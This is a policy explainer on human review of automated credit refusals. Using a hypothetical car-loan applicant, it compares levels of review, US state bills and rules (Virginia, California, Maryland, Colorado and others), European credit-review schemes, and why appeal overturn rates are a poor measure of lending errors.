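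The insurer keeps a good deal of control. It can ask for independent proof of the event and evidence that it affected the customer's credit, and can require her to apply within 60 days of her application or renewal. The model act doesn't fix the size of the exception, so one insurer might price the policy as if the customer had average credit, while another might move her up a single price band.

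Ana's hospital stay would probably qualify as a serious illness. Suppose her insurer charges $1,800 a year because of her credit history and would charge $1,500 without considering it. Her hospital bills and the dates of her two late payments would give her a good case for some or all of the $300 difference. She would have to connect the bills to the late payments, since an illness that did not affect her finances would not count.

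Nobody seems to publish national figures on how many customers request an exception or how many exceptions insurers grant. Both numbers are probably low, because a customer has to notice that her credit raised her premium, learn that exceptions exist, and then gather documents about what may have been the worst months of her life. An automatic exception would reach more people, but insurers don't normally know who has been ill or divorced.

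Under current law, Ana's insurer might have to make an allowance for her hospital stay, while the lender she asks to finance the same car would only have to consider it. Lawmakers could copy the list of events into lending law fairly easily, but the exception would be harder to copy. An insurer that makes an exception for Ana gives up at most $300 a year and usually goes on insuring her at a slightly lower price. Her lender would have to risk $9,000 on someone it had decided not to lend to.

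## When does a second look amount to an independent decision?

A lender that agrees to look at Ana's refusal again might only rerun its software, or it might make a completely new decision, and it could call either one a review. Her chances depend on what the reviewer is allowed to consider and what they can change.

### Six levels of review

The table sorts reviews into six levels and applies each one to Ana, who scored 618 against a cutoff of 640.

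| Level | What happens | Could Ana's result change? |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | The lender runs the model again on the same data | No |
| 2 | The lender corrects the data and runs the model again | Only if her file contains an error |
| 3 | A person checks that the model worked as designed | Only if something went wrong |
| 4 | A person weighs new evidence but keeps the cutoff | Only if the evidence raises her score by 22 points |
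| 5 | A person with power to override the model decides afresh | Yes |
| 6 | A body outside the lender decides or recommends | Yes, but the lender may be free to reject a recommendation |

Levels 1 to 4 are reconsideration, and levels 5 and 6 are independent determination. Only reviewers at levels 5 and 6 can approve an applicant whose score stays below the cutoff. Human involvement isn't enough to make a decision independent, since people also carry out the reviews at levels 3 and 4.

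If the lender reruns the model on the same data, Ana will normally get 618 again. She might score higher if she reapplies in a few months, even if nobody reviews the first refusal, because the lender would order a new credit report and late payments usually count for less as they age.

Level 2 can't help Ana because her record of late payments is accurate. If the late payments had been reporting errors, correcting them could have raised her score to 651 by restoring the 33 points she lacks compared with applicants just above the cutoff.

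At level 3, an employee might check that the software scored the right person's report and applied the right cutoff. Lombard, a British company that finances business equipment, describes a similar check in *Appeal a decision*. Its appeals team makes sure that the lender correctly took the appropriate information into account in its original decision. In Ana's case, the lender did. The hospital stay was never in the data, so leaving it out was not a processing mistake.

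Level 4 is the easiest to mistake for a fresh decision. An employee reads Ana's hospital bills, believes them and perhaps agrees that her real risk is 7%. But the scorecard has no points for illness, so her score is still 618 and the employee has to refuse her. Evidence helps at this level only if it changes something the model counts. A statement showing that she has paid down her cards since the lender ordered her report could raise her score by up to 34 points. Letting the employee add points for the illness would in effect be an override.

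At level 5, the reviewer can approve Ana at 618, which gives her a real chance, but no guarantee, of a different answer. The loan breaks even at a risk of 9.1%, so a reviewer who puts her risk at 7% should approve her, and one who puts it at 10% should refuse her.

Reviewers must also be able to use their power to override the model in practice. A reviewer who assumes the score is right unless the applicant proves otherwise, or who expects trouble from a manager after each override, is deferring to the model even if formally allowed to overrule it. This deference is hard to detect from outside, because reviewers may also almost never depart from the model when the model is good.

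An outside body doesn't share the lender's interest in defending its first decision. But it also doesn't lose $9,000 if Ana defaults, which is one reason governments usually let such bodies recommend loans but not order them.

### What US lenders offer voluntarily

Federal law doesn't require a card issuer to hear an appeal from a refused applicant, but many issuers will reconsider an application if the applicant phones or writes. This can work well when the problem is a mistyped income or a failed identity check. Issuers don't usually publish their criteria or success rates, so applicants can't tell whether the employee on the phone has the power to override the model.

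Apple and Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card in August 2019, with Goldman Sachs making the credit decisions. That November, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the bank had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent could not explain the difference. The resulting scandal made it public that the bank made new cardholders wait six months before they could appeal their credit terms.

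According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the bank again reviewed the couple's files, along with those of an Apple co-founder and his wife, who had a similar complaint. Within days it raised both women's limits to match their husbands'. It also dropped the six-month wait.

The Department, which regulates banks in New York, then examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and found no unlawful discrimination. The bank could identify lawful factors, such as income, debts or missed payments, behind its decision on each person who had complained to the Department. The Department doesn't explain why reviewing the two women's files again produced such different limits. The bank may have weighed the same facts differently or wanted the bad publicity to end, so the higher limits don't prove that the original ones were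 mistakes.

The Department criticised how the bank handled appeals. It thought the wait had frustrated customers who had little idea how the bank had set their terms, and that a "more nimble policy" would have left them feeling more fairly treated. It also said the bank's quick change of policy showed that it could review terms sooner. These findings mostly concern people who already had the card and wanted better terms, so they are only indirect evidence about refusals.

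In June 2020 the bank introduced a programme called Path to Apple Card for people it had refused. It invited some of them to follow steps such as paying on time and reducing their debts, and promised to approve those who completed the steps satisfactorily. By the time of the report, in March 2021, more than 70,000 people had enrolled, nearly 5,000 had got the card, and nearly a third were on track for approval in the following weeks.

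A programme that requires applicants to change their circumstances does not review the original refusal. Such a programme at Ana's car lender might still help her more than a sympathetic employee who has to keep to the cutoff, because she would be told to pay down her cards.

Lenders also use the phrase "second look" for an automated check that uses extra data. For some months Goldman Sachs offered one to applicants with little or no credit history whom it would otherwise have refused. If they agreed, Apple sent the bank their history of buying Apple devices and the payment methods on their accounts. Those who passed got a credit limit of up to $2,500. The bank ended the programme after concluding that the data didn't make its decisions more accurate. Extra information about an applicant can be true without helping to predict repayment, and that could also apply to a letter about a hospital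 stay.

### A model from employee benefits

US law already requires something like level 5 in another field. If an employer's health plan refuses to pay for an operation, the employee can appeal to someone who must reconsider the claim without deferring to the first decision. This rule is in a Labor Department regulation under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the 1974 law on workplace benefits.

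The eCFR regulation *Claims procedure* gives everyone who claims under a covered benefit plan a "full and fair review" of a refusal. They have at least 60 days to appeal. They can send new documents and see everything relevant to their claim free of charge. The reviewer must consider whatever they send, even if nobody considered it the first time.

Claimants under health and disability plans get more protection:

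- They have at least 180 days to appeal.
- The reviewer can't be the person who made the first decision or that person's subordinate.
- The reviewer must give the first decision no deference.
- If the refusal depended on a medical judgement, the reviewer must consult a suitably trained health professional who did not advise on the first decision.

For disability claims, the plan must also show the claimant any new evidence early enough for them to respond before it rejects the appeal. It can't base the hiring, pay or promotion of the people who decide claims on how likely they are to support refusals.

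Lawmakers could adapt much of this for lending. Ana could submit her hospital bills, and her lender could not ignore them just because they weren't in her original application. The ban on rewarding refusals would also be useful, since a lender could otherwise use bonuses to encourage reviewers to refuse applications. The requirement for a different reviewer would add little if software made the first decision, because almost any employee would qualify. The ban on deference would matter much more. A lender could implement it by having reviewers record their own view of an application before they see the score. Colorado's definition of meaningful human review similarly requires that the reviewer not default to the system's output.

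The analogy has a weakness, though. Benefit plans must make sure that decisions follow the plan's governing documents, so a reviewer can disagree with a colleague about whether an operation was medically necessary but can't pay for treatment that the plan excludes. If lenders could treat their cutoff like a term of the plan, the reviewer could examine Ana's file with an open mind and still have to refuse her, which would be level 4 again.

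A law modelled on this rule would therefore need to specify what the reviewer decides. A benefit plan promises to pay claims that meet its terms, but no lender has promised Ana a loan. One possible test is whether, on all the evidence, her risk of default is low enough for the lender to make money. The reviewer could then approve the loan without finding that the lender owed it to her.

The benefits rule makes the reviewer independent of the first decision, but not of the organisation. A claimant who loses the internal appeal can sue, but that appeal may be their last chance of a completely new decision. According to the opinion in *Cogdell v. Reliance Standard Life Insurance Company* (2026), a federal district court must usually defer to the administrator's decision if the plan gives the administrator discretion over eligibility and the administrator exercises it.

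A second look can also be slow. Disability plans ordinarily have 45 days to decide an appeal, and can take another 45 in special circumstances. Someone refused a loan for a car they need to get to work might not be able to wait that long.

### Ireland's outside reviewer

Some European countries involve outsiders when a bank refuses credit, but mainly for businesses. In one of the clearest examples, the Irish government set up Credit Review in 2010, after the financial crisis, for small firms and farms that banks had refused. According to the service's account in Chartered Accountants Ireland, it assigns each case to a reviewer from a panel of credit professionals, who judges whether the business is viable.

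A new law gave the service its own legal basis from 1 July 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Credit Review Act 2026 Commenced* (2026). The service covers credit of between €1,000 and €3 million, and borrowers pay a fee that depends on the amount. The government can later extend it beyond banks to other regulated lenders. Under the Oireachtas' *Credit Review Act 2026* (2026), a firm can also appeal if the bank's terms are harsh enough to amount to a refusal, or if the bank doesn't respond within 15 working days.

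The borrower normally has 30 days to apply. Section 26 of the *Credit Review Act 2026* (Irish Statute Book, 2026) requires the service to consider whether the borrower could repay, given its "likely future performance and income". The service can uphold the refusal or recommend that the bank lend on particular terms. The bank may reject the recommendation, but it must reply with its reasons within five working days, and the borrower gets a copy.

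That test would suit someone in Ana's position, because it concerns what she can pay from now on and doesn't require the service to apply the bank's cutoff. But the Act covers only small and medium-sized businesses and farmers, so it would not help her with a personal car loan. EU consumers have a separate right to ask the lender itself for a review.

Credit Review had received 1,425 applications since 2010 by the time of its twenty-third report, which covers 2023 and 2024. It had concluded 1,014 of them and decided 597 (59%) for the borrower, according to *Minister Donohoe welcomes Credit Review's Market Commentary Report*, from Ireland's Department of Finance. The upheld appeals led to €82.8 million in credit. By June 2026 the total was more than €86 million, according to the department's *Tánaiste publishes SME Credit Demand Survey for 2025* (2026).

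Totals in *Minister McGrath welcomes the 22nd Credit Review Report*, the Irish Department of Finance's announcement of the previous two-yearly report, imply that the service concluded only 92 cases between the two reports.

Borrowers who win a review don't always get a loan. The 597 include some whose bank promised only to look again if the business met certain targets. Yearly figures in a parliamentary answer, Oireachtas (2019), show that the service sided with 228 borrowers and 169 banks from 2014 to 2019. Of the 228, 53 did not receive credit. In another 33 cases, the bank agreed to lend after new information emerged during the review. Altogether, 208 borrowers got credit, about 41% of the 503 who had applied.

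Banks seem to have followed the recommendations more often in the early years. An earlier parliamentary answer, Oireachtas (2014), records that they lent in 160 of the first 167 cases the service decided in borrowers' favour. It attributes the other seven mainly to reasons other than the loan's viability.

Malta recently passed a similar law for sole traders and commercial partnerships. *The Introduction Of The Credit Review Office* (Magro, 2026) explains that a reviewer first offers mediation and, if that fails, makes a confidential recommendation that the bank can reject.

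### The UK's audited appeals

In 2011, the big UK banks agreed to hear appeals from businesses with a turnover of up to £25 million. An independent external reviewer, Professor Russel Griggs, oversaw the process. Bank of Ireland UK's *Lending Appeals Process* explains that the external reviewer assesses how well the appeals system works and does not review individual lending decisions. The bank's own staff decide each appeal, so whether an appeal reaches level 5 depends on what each bank lets its staff do.

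Firms made 2,177 appeals in the first year, and banks overturned 39.5% of the decisions, according to *Leave to appeal* (Griggs, 2013). A decision counted as overturned if the bank and the firm reached an agreement that satisfied both, even if the firm didn't get what it originally asked for. For example, the firm might have asked for £50,000 and settled for £30,000.

Griggs (2016) told the competition authority in *SME remedies* that the total had reached almost 16,000 appeals by July 2016, with around 30% overturned. The rate fell partly because banks started looking again at doubtful applications before refusing them, according to the sixth annual report, quoted in the trade magazine MPA. Griggs estimated there that the process had put well over £100 million back into the economy in six years.

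British lenders such as Lombard still offer appeals, but it is unclear whether anyone now holds the post of external reviewer.

### Credit mediation in France

In France, a business whose bank refuses a loan, cancels a credit line or won't reschedule a debt can ask for a mediator from the Banque de France, the central bank. The mediator contacts the firm within 48 hours and tries to negotiate an agreement between the firm and its lenders. The service is free, confidential and still running, according to Banque de France's *Saisir la médiation du crédit* (2026). Most of its cases concern existing loans, so it is only partly a remedy for refused applications.

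| Year | Eligible cases | Success rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2019 | 1,035 | 64% |
| 2020 | 14,147 | 50% |
| 2021 | 3,937 | 39% |
| 2022 | 2,364 | 43% |
| 2023 | 1,398 | 60% |
| 2024 | 1,288 | 65% |
| 2025 | 1,034 | 64% |
| 2026, first half | 501 | 58% |

The figures for 2019 to 2023 come from Banque de France's *La médiation du crédit en accompagnement des entreprises* (2024), and those for 2024 from its *La médiation du crédit a traité près de 1300 dossiers en 2024* (2025). The two most recent rows are from the bank's *La médiation du crédit en 2025* (2026) and *Médiation du crédit* (2026).

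The success rates exclude firms that the mediators turned away. In 2025 only 43% of requests were eligible, which implies about 2,400 requests in all. Mediation helped 554 firms, or fewer than one in four of those that asked. Some ineligible firms had waited until their finances were too weak, while others needed a different service or didn't supply the required documents.

None of the three schemes seems to publish how many of the resulting loans were repaid. The Irish and French authorities report how many jobs their work has protected, and the Irish also report the credit approved, but a firm that gets a loan may later default on it. Without repayment figures, nobody can tell whether the reviewers judged risk better than the banks or were only more generous.

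### Why overturn rates don't measure mistakes

In the year to March 2014, UK firms made 3,518 appeals and won more than 1,100 of them. Prosser (2014), in *Small talk*, a column in the Independent, described the winners as firms that banks had "wrongly turned down". The firms that appeal are not a random sample of those that banks refuse, so these figures don't show that banks got nearly a third of all their refusals wrong.

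Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 people, and 5% of these refusals are mistakes because the applicant's true risk was low enough for the loan to make money. That makes 500 mistaken refusals and 9,500 sound ones. People with a strong case are probably more likely to appeal, so suppose 20% of those mistakenly refused do so, compared with 1% of those soundly refused. This produces 100 appeals against mistakes and 95 against sound refusals. A perfect reviewer would overturn the 100 mistakes, or 51% of all appeals, which is about ten times the error rate among all refusals.

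In general, if *e* is the share of refusals that are mistakes, *a* the share of mistakenly refused people who appeal, and *b* the share of correctly refused people who appeal, a perfect reviewer's overturn rate is

(*e* × *a*) ÷ (*e* × *a* + (1 − *e*) × *b*)

This equals *e* only when *a* and *b* are the same, meaning that people with good and bad cases are equally likely to appeal.

The overturn rate can also understate the share of refusals that are mistakes. Suppose 20% of 10,000 refusals are mistakes, but only 1% of the people affected appeal because many are ill, busy or unaware that they can. If 2% of the others appeal, the reviewer sees 20 good cases and 160 bad ones, and overturns 11% even if every decision is correct. In the UK, both the government and Griggs believed that too few businesses knew the appeals process existed, according to the Law Society of Scotland's *Loosening the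 purse strings*.

Real reviewers make mistakes too. If the reviewer in the first example overturned 90 of the 100 mistaken refusals and 19 of the 95 sound ones, the overturn rate would rise from 51% to 56%, even though the reviewer's decisions would be worse.

The Irish figures show that the success rate of appeals can depend heavily on who appeals and who decides. Irish banks have internal appeals, and Bank of Ireland's *Business Credit Appeals Process* offers a full review by two independent reviewers before a firm can go to Credit Review. O'Donoghue's *Bank of Ireland almost always sticks to its guns* reports that between 2010 and 2015 the bank upheld 130 of 761 internal appeals, or 17%, while AIB upheld 366 of just over 1,200, or about 30%. Yet by early 2014, Credit Review had overturned 57% of the Bank of Ireland refusals it had decided and 53% of those from AIB. These rates can't all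 equal the share of each bank's refusals that were wrong, and there is no good reason to think that any of them does.

France's success rate fell from 64% to 39% in two years and then recovered. The pandemic changed both the economy and the kind of firm that asked for help, so the fall is poor evidence that banks had got better at judging risk.

An overturned refusal may not mean that the lender misjudged the information it had, because the reviewer may have seen new evidence, such as Ana's hospital bills. If the bank and the applicant negotiate a smaller loan, the original refusal is even harder to count as an error, because the bank may have been right to refuse the larger one.

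A lender could measure its error rate properly only by lending to a random sample of the people it refuses. If Ana's lender did this with 1,000 people who scored 618, it would expect to lose $288,000.

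## What have US lawmakers proposed?

Lawmakers have proposed three ways to involve a person in a decision like Ana's. A person could approve every refusal before the lender issues it. A person could review a refusal afterwards if the applicant asks. Or the applicant could opt out of automation at the start and have a person decide. Virginia's legislature considered advance approval in 2026, and new rules in California let businesses choose between an opt-out and an appeal.

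A lender's staff can review many files briefly or a few closely. Suppose a car lender receives 10,000 applications, refuses 2,900 of them and has 290 hours of staff time for human review. Suppose also that 5% of refused applicants would ask for a review and 2% of all applicants would opt out of automation.

| Who gets a person's attention | Files | Time for each file |
|---|---:|---:|
| Every applicant | 10,000 | Under 2 minutes |
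| Every refused applicant | 2,900 | 6 minutes |
| Refused applicants who ask | 145 | 2 hours |
| Applicants who opt out | 200 | 87 minutes |

Six minutes might be enough to notice that a credit report belongs to someone else, but probably not to read Ana's hospital bills and judge what they imply about her risk. Two hours would be plenty, though Ana would have to know that she could ask for a review. If half of the refused applicants asked, each would get only 12 minutes.

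Another drawback of an opt-out is that Ana would have to choose before she knew her score. If she was going to pass, she would give up an approval within minutes for a slower decision that might go against her.

### Virginia's plan for a person behind every refusal

Joshua Cole, a Democratic member of Virginia's House of Delegates, introduced *House Bill No. 999* (Virginia General Assembly, 2026) in January 2026. The original bill would have banned lenders from using automated systems that discriminated on grounds such as race, sex or disability, or from knowingly using systems that relied on close proxies for them, such as zip codes. Lenders would have had to tell applicants about the system, give them meaningful information about it on request, and test it for bias every year. It didn't require human review. Other parts of the bill covered employment, education and housing.

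The Virginia House's General Laws Committee then considered a substitute, a complete replacement text marked as offered on 6 February. The substitute removed the discrimination rules and everything outside lending. Under it, a lender could not use an automated decision system on an application unless a person had reviewed the application and approved the lender's final action.

The draft defined an automated decision system as any computational process used to evaluate an application, so it covered traditional points tables as well as machine learning. It also applied to approvals, so Upstart, which arranges more than 90% of its loans without intervention by its own staff, could have continued doing so in Virginia only if its partner banks provided the human involvement.

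The Virginia General Assembly substitute dated 10 February required human approval only for adverse actions, so lenders could have kept their instant approvals. This change would have removed most of the reviews at car lenders, which approve most applications, but a smaller share at card issuers, which approve less than half. The substitute also made a lender responsible for compliance when an outside company supplied or ran its system.

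The definition of adverse action still covered much more than outright refusals. It included refusing to lend substantially the amount requested and, unlike Regulation B, the bill made no exception for a counteroffer that the applicant accepts. A person might therefore have had to approve the lender's decision to offer Ana $8,000 instead of $12,000. The definition also included changes to existing credit, so a bank that cut thousands of card limits overnight might have needed a person to review each cardholder's application, which could be ten years old, and approve the cut.

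### What the Virginia reviewer could have done for Ana

The bill required the lender to authorise its reviewer to "approve, modify, or reject" the automated system's output. The reviewer could therefore have approved Ana at 618. Many voluntary reconsiderations give the reviewer less power than this.

But the bill gave her no right to submit anything. The review would have happened before she received the refusal, so she wouldn't yet have known she had something to explain. The reviewer could have approved her but wouldn't have had the information that might justify it.

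She could have sent the bills with her application and cited the lender's duty under Regulation B to consider evidence that a credit history is misleading. House Bill 999 would then have helped somewhat, because a person would have had to review the application before refusing her. Few applicants would think to do this, and those who knew their credit history was a problem would be the most likely to try.

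The bill also didn't define a review. It set no minimum time or training, and it didn't stop the reviewer from simply accepting the system's result. Virginia's State Corporation Commission, which regulates lenders there, could have done little to add such requirements, because state law limits its credit discrimination regulations to the scope of the CFPB's, and the CFPB has no rule on human approval. The bill let the Commission issue guidance on best practices, but lenders could presumably have ignored it.

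The bill would have required lenders to keep procedures "reasonably designed" to ensure compliance. A regulator might have objected if one employee approved several hundred refusals an hour, but the bill gave it no clear standard to apply.

The rule would also have been hard to enforce. The bill created no new basis for liability and no new remedies, so Ana would have struggled to sue if nobody had looked at her file. She probably wouldn't have found out, since the substitute had dropped the duty to tell applicants about automation. Virginia's Attorney General might still have asked a court to stop a lender that ignored the rule, using an existing power over violations of the state's credit discrimination law.

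One might expect compulsory approval to help people like Ana indirectly, by making refusals more expensive. The effect would be tiny. At $50 an hour, a six-minute review costs $5. Ana's lender expects to earn 900 − 9,900 × *p* on a loan with default risk *p*, so it would rather lend than pay for a refusal if

900 − 9,900 × *p* > −5

which means a risk below 9.14%. Without the review, its limit is 9.09%. Almost nobody's application falls between those two figures.

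### Why did the Virginia bill fail?

The bill died soon after a committee approved it unanimously. A subcommittee backed it 8 to 2 on 5 February, according to VPAP's *HB999* (2026), a record kept by a nonprofit that tracks Virginia politics. The Virginia House of Delegates' *General Laws Committee Agenda* (2026) shows that the full General Laws Committee approved the narrowed version 21 to 0 on 10 February. The committee sent the bill to the Appropriations Committee, which deals with spending.

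The next day, an Appropriations subcommittee voted 5 to 0 to lay the bill on the table, or set it aside. The names in the Virginia House of Delegates' *Appropriations* (2026) agenda include Delegates Price and Bloxom, who had voted for the bill a day earlier. The full committee took no further action, and LegiList's *HB 999* (2026) gives 18 February as the date the bill failed.

The official record gives no reason for setting aside House Bill 999. Delegate Reid moved to set aside four AI bills together, calling this "the most appropriate measure" at that point, according to Citizen Portal's *Appropriations Committee tables four AI-related bills in a single block* (2026), an automated summary of the meeting. The other three bills concerned chatbots that pose as licensed professionals, automated employment decisions, and AI more generally. Since the subcommittee dealt with all four in one vote,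 its members probably had doubts about passing AI laws that year, and may not have objected to human review of loans in particular. Cost may also have been a reason, although the agenda shows no fiscal impact statement for House Bill 999.

There is little sign that banks, the obvious opponents, fought House Bill 999. The Virginia Bankers Association's *3.19.26 meeting materials* (2026) include an 11 March list of bills that marks seven as "Oppose" and House Bill 999 only as "Monitor". This is weak evidence about what bankers thought of human approval, because the list still described the original discrimination bill. The narrowed version also lasted only a day before the subcommittee set it aside, so the association had little time or need to campaign against it.

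Members of the public said even less about the bill. The Virginia House of Delegates' *Public Comments for 02/05/2026 General Laws* (2026) contains two written comments under its number. One objects to all the listed bills and to casinos, and the other defends kratom, a plant that some people take for pain.

A revived bill would probably meet more resistance. In 2025 Virginia's legislature passed House Bill 2094, a broader law on high-risk AI that covered lending. The law firm Williams Mullen quotes a clause that treated banks, credit unions and mortgage lenders as compliant if they were already subject to regulators' rules or guidance on such systems. The Virginia Bankers Association worked on the proposal to make sure it recognised the rules banks already follow, according to its *Virginia General Assembly 2025 Session Recap* (2025). *Virginia Governor Vetoes Rate Cap and AI Regulation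 Bills*, in National Law Review, reports that then-governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it anyway. House Bill 999 had no clause treating banks as compliant on the basis of existing rules.

Virginia committees can carry a bill over to the following year, as one did in 2026 with a bill on companion chatbots. The Appropriations Committee didn't carry over House Bill 999, so supporters would have to introduce a new bill.

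### California's choice between an opt-out and an appeal

California's privacy regulator has written rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) that apply from 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's law. They cover "significant decisions", including whether to provide or deny lending services. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a business must either let people opt out of ADMT or let them appeal to a person with authority to overturn the decision. There are some exceptions, such as for certain hiring tools.

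The business chooses whether to offer the opt-out or the appeal. Most lenders would probably choose the appeal, because an opt-out would require them to run a separate manual process for anyone who wanted it, including people the software would have approved. An appeal process needs staff only when someone complains about a result.

The appeal would also suit Ana better, because the rules require the business to let her submit supporting information and the reviewer to consider it. She could wait for the refusal, learn from it that her late payments were the reason, and then send her hospital bills to someone with the power to approve her.

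The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A lender can avoid them by involving a person who meets three conditions:

- The person knows how to interpret and use the system's output.
- The person reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information.
- The person has authority to make or change the decision.

In effect, a California lender can avoid offering an appeal by adopting something like Virginia's design. California requires more of the reviewer than House Bill 999 did, since the reviewer must understand and analyse the output. But if a trained analyst studied Ana's score and credit report before refusing her, her lender would not have to offer the appeal in which she could have explained her illness.

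The rules apply to a company only if it has annual revenue above roughly $28 million, handles the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

The exemption for financial data matters much more. The rules implement California's main privacy law, which doesn't apply to personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law of 1999. That Act covers what people tell a lender when they apply for a personal loan, even if the lender refuses them. California's law also exempts much of the use of credit reports that the FCRA already regulates. So the rules probably don't cover Ana's application form or her credit report, even though they list lending as a significant decision.

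The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act protects people who borrow for personal, family or household purposes. A sole trader who applies for credit to get a business van may therefore be able to use California's rules when Ana can't, at least if the decision doesn't rest on a credit report.

### Human review at the credit bureau

Maryland's House Bill 1399 would put the reviewer at the credit bureau. Delegate Hill introduced it on 13 February 2026, and the House sent it to its Economic Matters Committee. The Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 1399* (2026) covers consumer reporting agencies that use algorithms to assemble or evaluate information about people. It combines all three designs:

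- Before a decision is final, every automated evaluation must be subject to human review within 24 hours.
- The process must allow for a faster review on request, in which a person looks at the evaluation within 48 hours of the request.
- People who opt out of automated decision-making must have a non-algorithmic alternative.

The bill's wording is hard to follow. The review on request is supposed to be the "expedited" one, yet its deadline is longer than the standard review's. The bill also requires random human review of at least 10% of evaluations, which would be pointless if a person had already reviewed them all. Perhaps "subject to" human review means only that a review must be available.

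Another clause would require the bureau's algorithms to have an error rate below 0.5% "when compared to human review". This assumes that the human reviewer is right whenever the two disagree, and that their disagreements are clear. If a formula puts Ana's risk of default at 12% and a person puts it at 10%, neither estimate is obviously wrong, and her later repayment or default wouldn't show which was better.

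Even a well-drafted version would do little about Ana's refusal. Her lender calculated the score itself, so a reviewer at the bureau might never see the 618. The reviewer could be more useful to people whose files wrongly include someone else's debts.

New York's Assembly Bill 773, sponsored by Linda Rosenthal, deals with lenders' own software. The bill was amended three times and reached its third reading, the last stage before a vote of the full Assembly, on 30 April 2026, according to PRIA's *Relates to the use of automated lending decision-making tools by banks*, a page on a bill-tracking site. The bill's title indicates that it concerns banks, but many car loans come from finance companies that aren't banks, and Ana's lender is one of them.

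### The right to question a profile

General privacy laws in Minnesota and Connecticut give people a right to question the result of profiling, which means automated processing that evaluates or predicts something about a person. The right applies when profiling leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It took effect in Minnesota in July 2025 and in Connecticut in July 2026.

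In Minnesota, a person can ask why the profiling led to the decision and see the personal data used. If feasible, the business must also tell them what they could have done to get a different result and what they could do in future. If the data were inaccurate, they can have them corrected and the decision re-evaluated. Connecticut's version is similar but limits correction and re-evaluation to decisions about housing.

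Neither law requires that a human reconsider the decision. A business could answer the question with an automated explanation and rerun its model on the corrected data. That would not help Ana, but Minnesota's duty to explain what she could do differently might be quite valuable. A lender that answered properly would have to tell her that paying down her cards could get her past the cutoff.

Ana can't use it for this purpose, though. Both states exempt banks and credit unions, as well as data covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, and the data exemption protects finance companies like her lender. As in California, federal privacy law already requires the lender to follow rules on sharing and securing her data, but it doesn't give her a way to question the lender's decision.

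### Federal proposals

Before these state measures, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had proposed a human alternative in its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a statement of principles with no legal force published in October 2022. Under one principle, people should be able to opt out of automated systems in favour of a person, where appropriate. They should also be able to reach someone who can consider and fix a problem if the system fails or they want to contest its decision.

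Senator Edward Markey introduced the AI Civil Rights Act in 2024 and again in 2025, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would direct the Federal Trade Commission to write rules on when people could choose a human decision and when they could appeal to a person. Under those rules, the Commission could require a fresh decision on new evidence, or it could accept a brief check of the system's output.

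### Can states still make their own rules?

The Trump administration and some members of Congress want to stop states from regulating AI separately. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have blocked most state laws on AI and automated decisions for ten years. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that part. In an executive order in December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for federal legislation to override them.

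An executive order can't repeal a state law. That takes an Act of Congress or a court ruling that federal law already overrides it. In late November 2026, Zweifel-Keegan still described the California and Colorado rules as taking effect on 1 January.

Older federal lending laws also limit what states can do. ECOA allows state laws that give applicants more protection, so it would probably have allowed Virginia's rule. The FCRA is stricter and overrides state law on several subjects, including lenders' duties to notify people they refuse because of a credit report. A state that required refusal letters to mention a right to human review might therefore face a legal challenge. National banks could also argue that federal law overrides state rules that significantly interfere with their powers, which include lending. A court would then have to decide whether six minutes of staff time per refusal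 was a significant interference.

### What AI developers require of lenders

Some AI companies already require human review in their terms of use. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 ban customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including credit, without human review. Anthropic's policy of the same period lists loan approvals and creditworthiness decisions as high-risk uses and requires a qualified professional to review the output before it becomes final. Google bans automated decisions made without human supervision if they seriously harm people's rights in fields such as finance.

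These terms probably affect few credit decisions now, because they apply to general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude, while most lenders score applicants with their own models or ones from specialist firms. The terms would matter if Ana's lender used a general-purpose model to read her letter about the hospital and adjust her estimated risk. Even then, only the AI company could enforce them, since Ana is not a party to the contract. The company may never learn how the lender made its decision.

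Like Virginia's bill, the policies also require a person to check the output but give the applicant no way to add to the file. A lender could comply by having an employee approve the refusal before sending it.

### How the state measures compare

| Measure | Who triggers review | Can the applicant add context? | Reviewer's power | Who is exempt | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia House Bill 999, final version | The lender, before every adverse action | No right to do so | Approve, modify or reject the result | No type of lender | Failed in February 2026 |
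| Maryland House Bill 1399 | The credit bureau, or the consumer on request | Not specified | Not specified | Lenders, since it covers only bureaus | Introduced in February 2026 |
| California's ADMT rules | The applicant, by opting out or appealing, depending on what the business offers | Yes, on appeal | Overturn the decision | Smaller businesses, and data under federal financial privacy law | Take effect on 1 January 2027 |
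| Minnesota's right to question profiling | The applicant | Only to correct inaccurate data | No human reviewer required | Banks, credit unions, and data under federal financial privacy law | In force since July 2025 |
| Connecticut's right to question profiling | The applicant | Only to correct data in housing decisions | No human reviewer required | Banks, credit unions, and data under federal financial privacy law | In force since July 2026 |

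## What does Colorado's right to human review give a refused borrower?

From 1 January 2027, people in Colorado can ask for a trained person to review a refusal if the lender used a scoring model in reaching it. Unlike the privacy laws of California, Minnesota and Connecticut, Colorado's law has no exemption for lenders or for data covered by federal financial privacy law, so it would cover Ana's car loan if she lived in Colorado and applied in 2027. But her lender would have to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and what that means in practice depends on rules that the state's attorney general revised twice in 2026.

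Governor Jared Polis signed the law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, on 14 May 2026. It replaces a 2024 law, *Senate Bill 24-205*, which aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the new law drops the old one's duty of reasonable care and its requirements for risk-management programmes and impact assessments. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the 2024 law never took effect in practice.

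### Which refusals count

The right applies when automated decision-making technology (ADMT) "materially influences" an important decision, and the law lists lending as one. The technology's output must be more than a minor factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking the applicant. Ana's score of 618 meets both conditions, because her lender refused her for scoring below 640.

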